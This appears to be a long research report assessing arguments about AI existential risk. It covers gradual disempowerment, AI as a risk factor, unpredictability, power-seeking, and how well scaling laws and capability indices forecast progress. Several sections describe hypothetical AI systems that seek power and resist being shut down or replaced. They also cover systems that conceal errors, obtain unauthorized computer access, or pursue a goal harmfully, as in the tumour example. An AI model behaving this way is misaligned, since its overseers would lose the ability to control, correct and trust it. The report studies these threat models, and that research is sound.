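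The share of US national income that goes to workers has stayed near 60 per cent for over a century. That is good evidence that the economy depends on people, but it also means that a century of mechanization did not start the decline the paper predicts. The reply is that earlier machines took over narrow tasks, such as weaving or arithmetic, and left people to do more complex work, while AI may do the complex work too. The scenario therefore begins with ordinary systems, but it could be completed only by much more advanced AI that can outcompete people at nearly everything.

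Kulveit and colleagues give no probability for their scenario, but they quote the researcher Andrew Critch, who in 2024 estimated a 50 per cent chance that humanity gradually cedes control to AGI and dies out as a result. His estimate is a personal judgement, like the extinction estimates quoted earlier.

### Making other catastrophes more likely

Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022), in *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*, consider how AI systems already in use, or likely within a decade, could worsen dangers that people already face, without assuming much more capable AI. They borrow the philosopher Toby Ord's idea of an "existential risk factor", a situation that makes an existential catastrophe more likely or makes humanity less able to respond to one. The usual example is a war between great powers, which might not end civilization but could push the countries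 involved to use nuclear or biological weapons.

They describe several ways AI could lead to catastrophe. If governments see AI as a race, they may trust one another less, which raises the risk of nuclear war, and developers may neglect safety as they work towards AGI. Social media companies use AI to choose posts that hold people's attention, and these posts are often false or designed to anger. People who believe them may refuse vaccines in a pandemic or oppose action on climate change. AI surveillance could also help a repressive government stay in power indefinitely, which would be an existential catastrophe under Ord's definition even if nobody died.

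The evidence is strongest for the first step in each route. Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment found AI surveillance in every major region, in both closed autocracies and advanced democracies. In 2016 Russia's Internet Research Agency used features of Facebook's feed to gather large groups of like-minded users and gradually prime them for disinformation. The later steps rest mostly on reasoning. To show that AI made a pandemic worse, for example, researchers would need to know how many people refused a vaccine because of what an algorithm showed them.

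The size of an effect matters as much as its direction. Suppose the chance of nuclear war in a given decade is 1 per cent, and rivalry over AI raises it by a tenth, to 1.1 per cent. Preventing that increase may be worth a great deal of effort, but nobody can work out its size from an arrow on a diagram. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen offer no such numbers. They judge relations between states especially important because these affect five of the six sources of existential risk in their diagram. This ranking counts strong and very weak effects equally, and they call it speculative.

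### One link: reliance on AI advice

Researchers can study the early steps before any catastrophe happens. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) examines how people use chatbots in real life and looks for what it calls situational disempowerment. This occurs when, for instance, following a chatbot's advice leaves someone with a distorted picture of reality or with value judgements that are not truly her own. Following advice doesn't count in itself, and a person who asks which boiler to buy may lose nothing by taking the answer. But if she asks whether to forgive her sister and simply adopts the chatbot's verdict, she has handed over a judgement that was hers to make.

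The study connects these conversations to gradual disempowerment through competition. Teams of people and AI might produce work that reflects different values from those of people working alone, but outcompete them by being faster or more capable. A growing share of important work would then drift away from what people value. The study describes this larger scenario as more permanent and more embedded in society than anything that happens in a chat. Evidence about conversations is relevant to whether working with AI changes the values reflected in people's work, but the effect of competition needs separate evidence.

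Attachment can make people more reliant. *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) describes a controlled study in which Nozawa and colleagues placed robots in homes to see whether the robots could comfort children separated from their mothers. The robots could not speak, but they offered touch and warmth. Within days, the children formed strong bonds with the robots and turned to them for security while their mothers were away. This is good evidence that attachment can form quickly, but we don't know whether it lasts or affects whose advice those children trust as adults. Jedlička accepts that there is no conclusive evidence yet of machines replacing people in the long term.

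Relying on an AI system's advice can cause harm if the system was trained on faulty data. Taddeo, McCutcheon and Floridi (2019), whom Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen cite, give the example of a system that recommends drug doses. Adding 8 per cent of faulty data during its training can change the recommended dose by more than 75 per cent for half of the patients. These figures measure changes in the recommendations, and a patient is harmed only if a doctor follows the advice. The harm becomes lasting if hospitals stop employing doctors who would notice a wrong dose. That step matters most for gradual disempowerment, but the dosing result doesn't test it.

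### Whether societies would adapt

People feared earlier machines too, and societies adjusted to them. Jedlička uses this history to argue against both Kasirzadeh's scenario and gradual disempowerment. He says both include feedback that makes the danger worse but none that slows it down, and both treat the public as onlookers. English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers smashed threshing machines in the 1830s. In 2023 Hollywood writers went on strike, partly to demand rules on AI. Many of the workers AI now threatens are highly skilled and may be better placed to organize.

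He also expects countries to take different paths. The European Union, with its strong tradition of workers' rights, may cope with job losses better than the United States, while China's government can control both the technology and what people hear about it. These differences are a serious problem for any claim that the whole world will permanently lose control, because the claim would be false if people stayed in charge in even one large region.

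Jedlička overstates what the scenarios leave out. Kasirzadeh draws the accumulative path as a zigzag to allow for partial recoveries, and Kulveit and colleagues ask directly whether people would notice what was happening and stop it. They answer that workers, voters and protesters have had power because employers and rulers needed them. A weavers' strike, for example, works only while the mill needs weavers. They also warn that countries that give up AI's economic benefits may fall behind, leaving people with the least influence in the most powerful economies.

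The historical evidence is inconclusive, since by Jedlička's account the direct effects of machine-breaking were often short-lived. He also warns of survivorship bias, the mistake of judging a danger only from the cases that people came through, and accepts that disempowerment could still happen. He thinks some resistance could turn violent, and that a government that suppressed an uprising might delay change for decades. International conflict over AI would also be a risk factor of the kind Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen describe. His argument is therefore stronger against the claim that decline would be smooth than against the claim that society is in danger.

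### How far a chain can stretch

With enough intermediate steps, anyone can connect almost any harm to human extinction. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen's diagram has an arrow from AI to environmental catastrophe because training large models causes carbon emissions. They cite an estimate that one language model caused 300 tonnes of carbon dioxide emissions, about as much as 125 return flights between New York and Beijing. The link is real, but that is less than one hundred-millionth of the more than 35 billion tonnes humanity emits each year. AI's energy use has grown enormously since then, which is a reason to measure the link again.

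The probability of a chain also falls quickly as steps are added. If a chain has five steps, and each has an even chance of following from the one before, the whole chain has a probability of about 3 per cent. Defenders of the scenarios can reply that several routes may lead to the same end, and that feedback can make later steps more likely. That is a fair reply, but they need evidence for the feedback too.

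Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen also use the futurists' argument that even a small chance of existential catastrophe is worth reducing. The argument may justify studying the subject, but it cannot show which chain deserves attention first, because it applies equally to every chain that ends in extinction.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) sets a stricter test for the last step, under which people are permanently disempowered only if they lose meaningful influence over civilization's direction and lose for good any realistic means of regaining it. The biased welfare program described earlier does not meet this test. Its effects may last for decades, but voters can still replace the minister and courts can order repayment. The program would come closer to meeting the test if the government abolished appeals and dismissed every official who knew how to assess a claim by hand, and closer still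 if the same thing happened in courts, banks and armies around the world.

Work on present harms is therefore also work against existential risk when it protects a means of recovery that a plausible chain of events would destroy. A campaigner who defends the right to appeal to a human official may be doing both, and so may an engineer who makes sure staff can run a power grid without AI. A funder can ask them which means of recovery they are protecting and what evidence there is that AI threatens it. An auditor who corrects one biased formula may have no answer, but she has still helped the families who would have lost their benefits.

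## The argument that long-term risk depends on unpredictability

In the scenarios of gradual decline, each step follows from motives people already understand, such as a firm's wish to cut costs. A different argument is that the long-term risk from AI, the risk from systems much more advanced than today's, depends on how unpredictable AI systems become as they mature. If people could foresee what these systems could do and how they would act, they could prepare, and most of the danger would go away.

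### Who makes the claim

Hardly anyone states outright that long-term risk depends on unpredictability, and the best-known sentence on the subject is about control. In *Transcendence looks at the implications of artificial intelligence* (2014), Hawking, Russell and the physicists Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek wrote that the long-term impact of AI depends on "whether it can be controlled at all". Being able to control something is different from being able to predict it. A rider may know exactly when a horse will bolt and still fail to hold it, and a parent can stop a toddler without knowing what the child will do next. The four scientists used the word "predict" about AI's benefits, saying that they could not predict what people might achieve with its help. They also compared the situation to a message from an alien civilization announcing its arrival in a few decades. In that comparison,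 people know roughly when the aliens will come, and the complaint is that nobody is getting ready.

Kurbalija's *How can we deal with AI risks?*, written in November 2023 for Diplo, which trains diplomats, links long-term risk to ignorance much more directly. He matched short-, middle- and long-term risks to "known knowns", "known unknowns" and "unknown unknowns". He classed job losses and fake videos as known knowns because people are familiar with them and existing laws often apply. He thought a few companies might control all AI knowledge within 5 to 10 years, and classed this as a known unknown because people can see it coming but not how bad it will be. He classed extinction as an unknown unknown.

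Extinction by AI is wrongly labelled an unknown unknown, which is something nobody has thought of. People have been describing it for decades without knowing whether it will happen, so it is a known unknown. *An Overview of the Risk-based Model of AI Governance* (2025) has the same problem. It uses catastrophic risks to illustrate "harms which are unknown and possibly even inconceivable", just after listing several that people have conceived of, such as AI systems that resist being shut down. Kurbalija complained that long-term risks dominated the debate because they were the most dramatic. He did not conclude that they deserved the most attention.

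The Future of Life Institute's pause letter is about systems that companies were already building. It describes "digital minds" that not even their creators could "understand, predict, or reliably control", so it treats failing to predict them and failing to control them as separate problems. Under its proposal, developers should create powerful systems only once they are confident that the effects will be positive and the risks manageable, and they need better reasons for confidence when the possible effects are larger.

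The UK government's *Frontier AI*, a discussion paper for the 2023 summit rather than a statement of official policy, says that a model's average performance across many tasks improved fairly predictably with more computing power and data. But it says no one could reliably predict which specific new capabilities a larger model would gain.

Grey and Segerie come closest to claiming that long-term risk depends on unpredictability when they write that unpredictability "amplifies all other AI risks". They reason that if experts keep expecting dangerous capabilities later than they arrive, companies and governments will plan for the wrong date and safety measures won't be ready. However, they list unpredictability as one of five amplifiers, alongside races between developers, accidents, companies' indifference to known harms, and failures to cooperate. They also apply it to every kind of AI risk,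 including misuse of existing systems.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the science that Bengio chaired, identifies the fundamental challenge as deep uncertainty about how general-purpose AI will develop, rather than any single risk.

The boldest version of the argument comes from an older paper, *Unpredictability of AI* (Yampolskiy, 2019), which offered a proof that nobody can precisely and consistently predict the actions of a system smarter than people, even if they know its goals. Yampolskiy argued that if a person could accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions, that person could make the same decisions and so would be just as smart. But a superintelligence is by definition smarter than any person, so nobody can accurately predict its decisions. Yampolskiy concluded that completely safe AI will always be impossible, though people can still make AI safer.

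The proof assumes that anyone who can predict a decision must be clever enough to reach it alone, but an engineer with a second copy of the program might predict its choices by running the copy first. The proof also concerns only exact actions. Yampolskiy accepts that statistical predictions can do better than chance, and those are often enough. An electricity company can predict roughly how much power a city will use in an evening without knowing what each customer will do. Safety doesn't always require predicting every action either, since a program's possible actions may be limited. For example, a chess program can only make chess moves, even if nobody expects the ones it chooses.

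*Why They Disagree* (2025) maps the chains of reasoning that speakers give for their opinions on AI risk. Ten speakers argued that self-improving AI would escape human control, and nine argued that rapid progress would outpace safety and foresight. These numbers are small, but they suggest that the argument from unpredictability is not a fringe view among people who worry about AI.

### Four things that may be unpredictable

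A person who calls AI unpredictable may have any of four things in mind. A model that can find security flaws in software illustrates them all:

- Which capabilities appear: a company trains a model to write code and discovers afterwards that it can also break into computer networks.
- When they appear: everyone expects a model with that skill eventually, but it could come next year or in ten years.
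- How a system behaves in new situations: the company knows about the skill and tells the model to test one network only, but can't be sure that it will obey during a task unlike any in its training.
- How society responds: engineers understand the model well, but nobody knows whether banks will use it to repair their software before criminals use it to attack them.

New capabilities are hard to foresee partly because developers can predict a model's general performance better than its performance on a particular task. "Scaling laws" let them predict, from the computing power and data they plan to use, how well a model will guess the next word of a text. Models that do this very well tend to be good at other things too, but the connection with any particular task is loose. People can also add capabilities after training. The UK government's paper mentions better prompts, tools such as web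 browsers, and "scaffolds", which are programs that let a model plan a long task and carry it out step by step. These cost very little compared with training. Testers who examine a model at release therefore can't see everything that users will later be able to do with it.

AI behaviour is also hard to foresee because developers specify only a learning process, whereas programmers of ordinary software write instructions for each thing it does. That process produces hundreds of billions of numbers that don't correspond neatly to ideas a person could understand. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, recounts an experiment in which researchers trained a program to open chests with keys, and it learned to pursue keys as well. When keys were plentiful, it gathered them and ignored the chests. This was hard to predict from its earlier success, because a program that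 pursues keys behaves much like one that pursues open chests when keys are scarce.

No advance in the science of AI would make society's response fully predictable, because that response depends on people. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the effect of a given level of capability depends on where people deploy the systems, how they use them and how others react.

The original claim also says that systems become less predictable as they mature, but experts disagree about this. Yampolskiy suggests estimating how surprising a system will be from the gap in intelligence between it and the person trying to predict it, so surprises should grow as systems become more intelligent. Thorstad expects the opposite for one kind of surprise. He argues that as developers train more capable systems on a wider range of material, mistakes like the one with the keys should become less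 likely, much as they do in people. Both could be right, because a system's methods could become harder to predict while its mistakes become rarer. A layman may not understand a surgeon's technique but still be sure that she won't operate on the wrong leg. The question for long-term risk is whether dangerous behaviour becomes harder to foresee, and this report examines the record on that later.

### Known odds and unknown odds

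In 1921 the economist Frank Knight distinguished risk, where people know the odds, from uncertainty, where they don't. An insurer who covers a million drivers knows from past years roughly how many will crash, so she can set a price even though she can't tell which ones will. She has no such history for losses from an AI system that escapes its owner's control.

*Dark Speculation* (2025), which proposes ways for insurers, governments and AI companies to assess these dangers, assumes that nobody can list all the relevant events. An assessor would therefore have to guess both the probability of each disaster on a list and how much the list leaves out. *An Overview of the Risk-based Model of AI Governance* makes the related point that discussions of "risk regulation" often turn out to be about uncertainty.

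*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) attributes most of the uncertainty about advanced AI to incomplete knowledge. Research can sometimes reduce this kind of uncertainty, but it can't predict the roll of a fair die. Some of the gaps in knowledge have technical causes. There is little historical data, and developers can barely explain how a model's capabilities arise from its internal mathematics. But outside researchers also often can't inspect a model's weights, the numbers set during training, although companies could choose to let them. That part of AI's unpredictability comes from the way the industry works, and it need not grow as the technology matures.

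If nobody can estimate the chance of a catastrophe, that ignorance is not evidence that the chance is large.

### The argument and its weak points

The pieces that these writers supply fit together into a single argument:

1. People will build AI systems much more capable than today's.
2. Nobody will be able to foresee the capabilities or behaviour of those systems well enough.
3. Safeguards depend on that foresight.
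4. Some failures will be impossible to undo.
5. Therefore, what people cannot foresee largely determines long-term risk.

In July 2025, Brookings disputed the expectation that AI systems would become much more capable. It argued that exponential growth can't continue forever in a finite world, and cited a survey of 475 AI researchers in which 76 per cent thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce general intelligence. Its evidence of a slowdown was soon out of date, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* still includes a plateau near current levels among the plausible scenarios for 2030. However, the argument from unpredictability doesn't depend on general intelligence, current methods or a particular date. A system much better than today's at one dangerous task would be enough. Developers' investments suggest that they expect further gains, although companies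 have misjudged technologies before.

An example from chess counts against the claim that nobody can foresee enough. It comes from *Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, a page that accompanies Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The reader imagines playing against the program Stockfish. Only someone at least as good at chess could predict its moves, but the reader can easily predict that it will win. On this view, as a system gets smarter, its actions become harder to predict, but it becomes easier to predict that it will reach its goal. Yampolskiy quotes others who thought people could foresee a good deal. Michael Nielsen suggested ruling out any future that would break the laws of physics. Bostrom thought that if several superintelligent agents competed, economic reasoning would predict some of their behavior.

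How much foresight is enough depends on what people need it for, and this kind may still be too little to keep them safe. A chess program's designers chose its goal, and the rules limit how it can win. Thorstad quotes an example of Russell's in which people ask a superintelligent system to cure cancer as quickly as possible. Within weeks it gives tumours to every living person, because that is the fastest way to run the medical trials. Correctly predicting that the system would find a cure would not have protected anyone.

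Some safeguards require very little prediction. A fuse protects a house whichever appliance fails. Grey and Segerie recommend similar measures against "unknown unknowns", including layering defences and releasing a system in stages. A company that runs a model on its own servers can also withdraw it if something goes wrong. In *Something Mysterious Is Happening*, Tkeshelashvili (2026) describes a warning system that she and her colleagues at the Institute for Security and Technology adapted from intelligence agencies' methods. They watch for seven signs that people may be losing control of an AI system, such as the system concealing its errors to avoid being replaced or obtaining computer access that nobody authorized.

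The reply is that these measures also depend on forecasts. A fuse works because electricians know that many faults draw too much current. Releasing a system in stages works if its failures appear early, while few people depend on it. Tkeshelashvili's list of warning signs works if a dangerous system shows one of them, and withdrawing a model works only if nobody has copied it. Testing is similarly limited because, as the UK government's paper points out, testers can't try every situation and can't reliably infer from the ones they try what will happen in the rest. So safeguards do depend on foresight, but mostly on foreseeing the kinds of failure that can occur. That weakens the argument, because people are better at foreseeing kinds of failure than particular failures.

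Some failures are irreversible. Grey and Segerie argue that existential catastrophes call for prevention because nobody would be left to learn from the mistake. In a footnote, they acknowledge research that gives an extremely low probability to a collapse from which no civilization ever recovers. Most failures are far smaller, and people repair the damage and change the rules afterward. But a step can be irreversible without causing a collapse. If a company publishes a model's weights, anyone can copy them and the company can't take them back. If users later discover a dangerous capability that the testers missed, it will remain available to everyone who kept a copy. This can already happen, and in such a case unpredictability and irreversibility make each other worse. Irreversibility doesn't depend on unpredictability, though, because a catastrophe would be just as permanent if everyone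 had predicted it.

Even if all the premises are true, they show only that unforeseen failures are one source of long-term risk. To show that such failures "largely" determine that risk, someone would have to compare them with foreseeable dangers.

### Dangers that people can foresee

A long tradition of argument bases the danger on what is predictable about advanced AI. Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) that sufficiently advanced systems of any design would have certain "drives", such as a drive to improve themselves, unless people deliberately counteracted them. Even a system with a harmless goal could therefore do harm. In 2012, Bostrom developed the idea as "instrumental convergence", which means that some things, such as resources and staying switched on, are useful for almost any goal. On this account, people can predict something important about a system without knowing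 its ultimate goal.

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, tested that reasoning mathematically. He modelled ignorance about an agent's goals by treating them as random, with every outcome equally likely to be its favourite, and asked what most such agents would do. He also assumed that the agent always chose whatever best served its goals, which real systems may not do.

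We can sometimes predict what an agent will probably do without knowing which outcome it prefers. Suppose there are three possible outcomes, A, B and C, and each is equally likely to be the agent's favourite. One choice leads to A, and the other lets the agent pick B or C later, so there is a two-thirds chance that it will keep its options open. If there are instead four outcomes, and the agent must choose between keeping A and B open and keeping C and D open, both choices leave it with two options, so neither is more likely.

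Tarsney found some truth in the claim that agents will tend to seek power, but thought it might have limited use for prediction. In many situations, nobody can rank the options by how much power they give without knowing something about the agent's goals. The claim is more useful for an agent with a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, since such power would let it bring about almost any outcome it wanted.

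Thorstad accepts that power would help with many goals but doubts that much follows from this. He writes that money would help him too, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. The argument for catastrophe requires agents to pursue power so far that humanity permanently loses control, and evidence that power is useful is far from enough to show that they would. Many faults in a system's goals would also be trivial. For example, a system that cared slightly too much about people drinking green tea would have the wrong goal but do no great harm.

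To test the cancer example, Thorstad asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that was already well behind the best, whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up its research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. This is fair evidence that language models understand more about what people want than Russell's imagined system did, but weaker evidence about how they would behave. A model that answers correctly when asked about a hypothetical plan may still act differently in the middle of a long task.

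Thorstad mainly criticizes the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's version of the argument. Carlsmith holds that by 2070 it will become possible and affordable to build powerful systems that pursue goals, and that people will have strong incentives to do so. He argues that systems with the right goals will be much harder to build than systems with the wrong goals that still look attractive to use. He also argues that some systems with the wrong goals will seek power over people, and that their power will grow until humanity has none left, which will be an existential catastrophe.

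None of these steps mentions unpredictability, but the argument works only if the faulty systems look attractive. If developers could see the fault in a particular system, they would have a strong reason not to release it. Tarsney likewise says that the argument needs a further premise, that developers would struggle to be confident before release that they had trained out the tendency to seek power. In this rival account, the danger is that agents will seek power, as predicted, and people might fail to prevent it because a particular system is hard to check. Unpredictability therefore plays a part, but a smaller one than Yampolskiy gives it.

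Misuse is easier to predict, because the AI system may be working as its designers intended. Security officials can name the likely attackers and many of their targets. But even where the type of harm is obvious, they may not know when a capability will be good enough to matter.

Companies also do harm they have already predicted. Grey and Segerie give the example of Ford, which learned that the fuel tank of its Pinto could blow up when another car hit it from behind. The company worked out that paying victims' claims would be cheaper than recalling the cars, and went on selling them. Tobacco companies learned from their own research that cigarettes caused cancer and kept selling them for decades. Better forecasts would not have helped the victims, because the companies already had the information. If an AI developer behaved the same way, its executives' incentives would be a bigger problem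 than its model's unpredictability.

Unpredictability also means that outcomes could be better than expected. The UK government's paper reports that AI had greatly surpassed expert predictions in many fields and fallen short in others, and that people had often predicted breakthroughs that never came. Yampolskiy thinks surprises are more likely to be bad, because there are infinitely many ways to reach any goal and the great majority have side effects that people would hate. This argument is strong only for a system that chooses its methods at random. Language models learn a good deal about what people object to from the enormous amount of human writing in their training data, so the proportion of bad methods among all possible ones doesn't show how often these models would choose one.

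Finally, today's systems are unpredictable too, as the 2023 pause letter complained and Tkeshelashvili wrote this year, so unpredictability is not what makes a risk long-term. The program that hoarded keys was unpredictable but harmless, because it could do so little and anyone could turn it off. Unpredictable behaviour becomes more dangerous as a system becomes more powerful and harder to stop. On that point, Hawking and his co-authors, who wrote about control, were more accurate than many who quote them.

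### When unpredictability makes a catastrophe more likely

The strongest part of the case is Grey and Segerie's point about timing, and a simple calculation shows when it holds. Suppose engineers need 24 months to prepare safeguards against a dangerous capability, and forecasters expect that capability in 36 months. If the forecasters' errors follow a normal distribution (a bell curve), the capability has about a two-thirds chance of arriving within one standard deviation of the expected date.

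If the standard deviation is 6 months, the capability would have to arrive two standard deviations early to come before the safeguards, and the chance of that is about 2 per cent. If it is 18 months, the capability would have to be only two-thirds of a standard deviation early, and the chance rises to 25 per cent. The expected date and the engineers' schedule are the same in both cases, so the chance rises only because the forecast is less reliable.

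Now suppose that forecasters expect the capability in 18 months, before the safeguards will be ready. If the standard deviation is 6 months, there is an 84 per cent chance that the capability comes first. If it is 18 months, the chance falls to 63 per cent. The safeguards will be ready in time only if the capability arrives late enough, and a less reliable forecast makes such a delay more likely.

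In general, if the safeguards take *s* months and the capability is expected in *m* months, with a standard deviation of σ months, the chance that the capability comes first is Φ((*s* − *m*)/σ). Here Φ(*x*) is the share of the bell curve that lies below the point *x* standard deviations above its centre. As σ grows, the fraction shrinks towards zero and the chance moves towards 50 per cent, rising in the first example and falling in the second. If risk is measured by this chance, unpredictability adds risk only when people expect the safeguards to be ready first.

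That measure doesn't include how long people remain unprotected, and a gap of a week is much better than a gap of two years. The last column below gives the average gap, counted as zero whenever the safeguards come first.

| Capability expected in | Standard deviation | Chance it comes before the safeguards | Average time without safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 36 months | 6 months | 2% | Less than 2 days |
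| 36 months | 18 months | 25% | 2.6 months |
| 18 months | 6 months | 84% | 6.5 months |
| 18 months | 18 months | 63% | 9.1 months |

When forecasters expect the capability in 18 months, the wider error makes a gap less likely but longer on average, because the early arrivals are much earlier. Under the wide curve, there is a 16 per cent chance that the capability already exists unnoticed, which appears in the table as an arrival today. Someone who fears long gaps more than short ones has a reason to dislike unpredictability in both cases.

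An unreliable forecast also differs from one that is consistently too late. Grey and Segerie mostly describe the second problem, since they complain that experts keep underestimating progress. If forecasters said 36 months when they should have said 24, the true chance of arrival within 24 months would be 50 per cent instead of 2, even with a standard deviation of only 6 months. Forecasters who learned that they were usually a year late could move their dates forward, but that would not correct errors that fell equally on both sides. Checking the forecasting record would show how far the errors have run in one direction.

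Safeguards can also run late. Suppose the 24 months is an estimate with a standard deviation of 8 months, and that its errors are independent of errors about the capability. The combined standard deviation is then 10 months, since 6² + 8² = 10², and the 2 per cent chance becomes about 12 per cent. The chance rises because the safety work is less predictable, even though the AI is as predictable as before.

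Nobody can confidently give the expected date or standard deviation for a real capability, so these figures are only illustrative. Preparing safeguards faster would also reduce the danger, even if forecasts didn't improve. If a capability is expected in 36 months, with a standard deviation of 18 months, preparing the safeguards in 12 months instead of 24 would cut the chance of being too late from 25 per cent to 9 per cent.

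## How well the growth of AI capabilities has been predicted

Researchers have been forecasting the growth of AI capabilities for years, so their forecasts can be used to test the premise that nobody can foresee it. Broad averages of capability have been fairly predictable about a year ahead. Particular skills have been harder to predict, and a forecast that simply extended the trend of 2023 and 2024 would have been off by about three years by 2026.

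### Scaling laws

Scaling laws, as the previous section explained, let developers predict how well a planned model will guess the next word of a text. They measure this by the model's "loss", a penalty that grows as the probability it gives to the correct word shrinks. A simple scaling law for the average loss is

*L* = *E* + *aC*⁻ᵇ

where *L* is the loss, *C* is the computing power, and *E* is the loss that would remain however good the model was, because nobody can always guess a writer's next word. Researchers find *a* and *b* by training small models and fitting a curve to the results. If *b* is 0.05, for example, ten times as much computing power cuts the removable part of the loss by about 11 per cent, and the next tenfold increase cuts what remains by another 11 per cent.

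Loss is only loosely related to any one skill because it is an average over an enormous amount of text. Suppose one word in a million depends on multiplying three-digit numbers. A model that suddenly learned to multiply them would predict those words far better, but its average loss would hardly change.

*Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli et al., 2022) argues that the predictable part of this combination drove rapid development, because a company could expect a larger model to be useful. It also argues that the unpredictable part made it hard to anticipate what would happen once people started using the model.

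### The dispute over emergent abilities

The same year, Wei and colleagues used the term "emergent" for these unpredictable abilities in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022). An emergent ability is absent in smaller models and present in larger ones. Typically, researchers show each model a few worked examples and then ask it a question. Models below a certain size do no better than chance, and above that size scores climb steeply. A developer who had tested only the smaller models could not have predicted the improvement from their scores.

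Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in 2023 that many of these jumps come from the way researchers score tests. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025), which reviews the dispute, calls this the "mirage" hypothesis. Many tests give no credit for a partly correct answer. Suppose a task has ten steps, all of which must be right, and the model has the same independent chance of success at each. If it gets each step right 50 per cent of the time, it completes the whole task only 0.1 per cent of the time (0.5¹⁰ ≈ 0.001). At 90 per cent accuracy per step, it completes the task 35 per cent of the time, and at 97 per cent, 74 per cent of the time. Steady improvement at the steps therefore looks like a sudden jump to someone who counts only completed tasks. *Brain in a Vat* (2023) adds that the jump looks sharper when researchers have tested only a few models, widely spaced along the curve.

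Small tests make the effect worse. A model with a 0.1 per cent success rate has about an 82 per cent chance of getting nothing right on a test of 200 questions, so researchers would probably record the ability as absent. With 10,000 questions, they could expect about ten correct answers and would see that the ability was present but weak. Schaeffer and colleagues also made this argument, and claimed that some jumps disappear with better statistics.

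There is good evidence that scoring methods don't fully explain the jumps in performance. Wei and colleagues had already scored three tasks in several ways, some of which gave partial credit, and the jump appeared each time. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of the field, lists tasks where performance still looks discontinuous under the supposedly smoother measures, such as modular arithmetic and writing words in the phonetic alphabet. It also questions a criterion for emergence that requires the gap between the best and worst scores to be 100 times the median difference.

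A smooth measure can also mislead. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du et al., 2024) shows this with the Brier score, which adds up the squared errors in a set of probabilities, so lower is better. Suppose a test has four options per question. One model always puts all its confidence in the first option, and another gives each option 25 per cent. Neither knows anything about the questions, but the first model's average score is 1.5 and the second's is 0.75. Researchers who plotted the score could see a gentle improvement even though the models had learned nothing about the subject. If a later model did learn the subject, the earlier improvement would make that gain look gradual.

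Du and colleagues found that some abilities appear once a model's training loss falls below a certain threshold, whichever metric researchers use to measure them. Forecasters who already know the threshold for an ability can use scaling laws to estimate when the next model will reach it. The finding is much less useful for predicting abilities that no model has yet shown, because nobody knows their thresholds.

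The reply by Schaeffer and colleagues is correct for many tasks, and developers can apply it by measuring progress on the steps of a task before any model completes the whole. But the harm from a dangerous capability often depends on the whole task. A break-in that fails at the ninth step of ten may do little damage, so a defender needs to know when the attacker will complete all ten.

Accurate measurements of how well a model performs individual steps may still give poor forecasts of how well it performs long tasks. Suppose a task has 100 steps, all of which must be right, and a forecaster expects the next model to get 99 per cent of steps right. The forecaster would then predict that the model completes the task 37 per cent of the time. If the model actually gets 99.5 per cent of steps right, it completes the task 61 per cent of the time. An error of half a percentage point per step therefore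 produces an error of 24 points for the whole task. Real agents can notice and repair some of their mistakes, which complicates the calculation and doesn't make forecasting easier.

### Predicting scores on particular tasks

Researchers have since tried to predict test scores directly. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) describes earlier attempts as substantially noisier and less reliable than predictions of loss, but more recent results are better. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) found that accuracy on several popular benchmarks (standard tests for comparing models) rose predictably with the computing budget for a model's initial training. *Predicting Task Performance with Context-aware Scaling Laws* (2025) also accounted for how much text the model was given as input, and predicted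 the performance of two versions of Llama 2, a Meta model from 2023.

The most precise of these results comes from *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026). The researchers held that no single formula fits every task, because scores on some tasks rise steadily as models grow, while others level off and a few get worse. They instead trained a neural network to extend each task's curve, using the scores so far and detailed data on the model's loss. Across 66 tasks its average error was 1.99 per cent, against 3.56 per cent for the usual S-shaped curve. It also worked on kinds of models and tasks that were not in its training data.

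This is strong evidence against the claim that particular skills are unpredictable in principle. However, the method needs a test and a series of earlier scores on it, so a biosecurity team that has never written a test for some laboratory skill can't use it to predict that skill. The average error over 66 tasks can also be small when the error on one of them is large, and that one may be the dangerous task.

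These studies mostly concern initial training on large amounts of text, but developers now do a great deal to a model afterwards. *Prescriptive Scaling* also cites the problem that training a model at that later stage on the tasks in a test, or similar ones, can make its scores look more predictable than the underlying skill.

### A steady index with a break in it

Many forecasters combine results from different tasks instead of looking at each task separately. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI, merges scores from many benchmarks into the Epoch Capabilities Index. It drew one straight line through the models that set records between March 2023 and February 2025, and another through the reasoning models that set records from September 2024 onwards. Reasoning models work through a problem at length before answering. The first line rises by 6 points a year and the second by 14.

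The second line has predicted scores well. Epoch AI fitted it to 13 models, the last released in June 2026, and extended it to give a 90 per cent interval for the next record. The line's prediction for early November was about 168, with an interval from 164 to 174. That month, Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 174, which is at the upper edge of the interval and about five months ahead of the line. If the trend still held, a score that high had roughly a 5 per cent chance, so it is weak evidence that progress has sped up again.

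The first line, which had reached about 136 by February 2025, would have been a very bad guide to later scores. Someone who extended it at 6 points a year would have expected a score of 143 in June 2026, when Claude Fable 5 scored 162, and would not have expected 162 until 2029. Their mistake would have been to assume that developers would keep improving models in the same way, just as developers were finding a better one.

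That break was uneven. In an earlier analysis, Epoch AI found an acceleration on three of the four measures it examined, with the evidence concentrated in programming and mathematics. A forecaster could not simply have doubled the old rate to predict progress in other skills.

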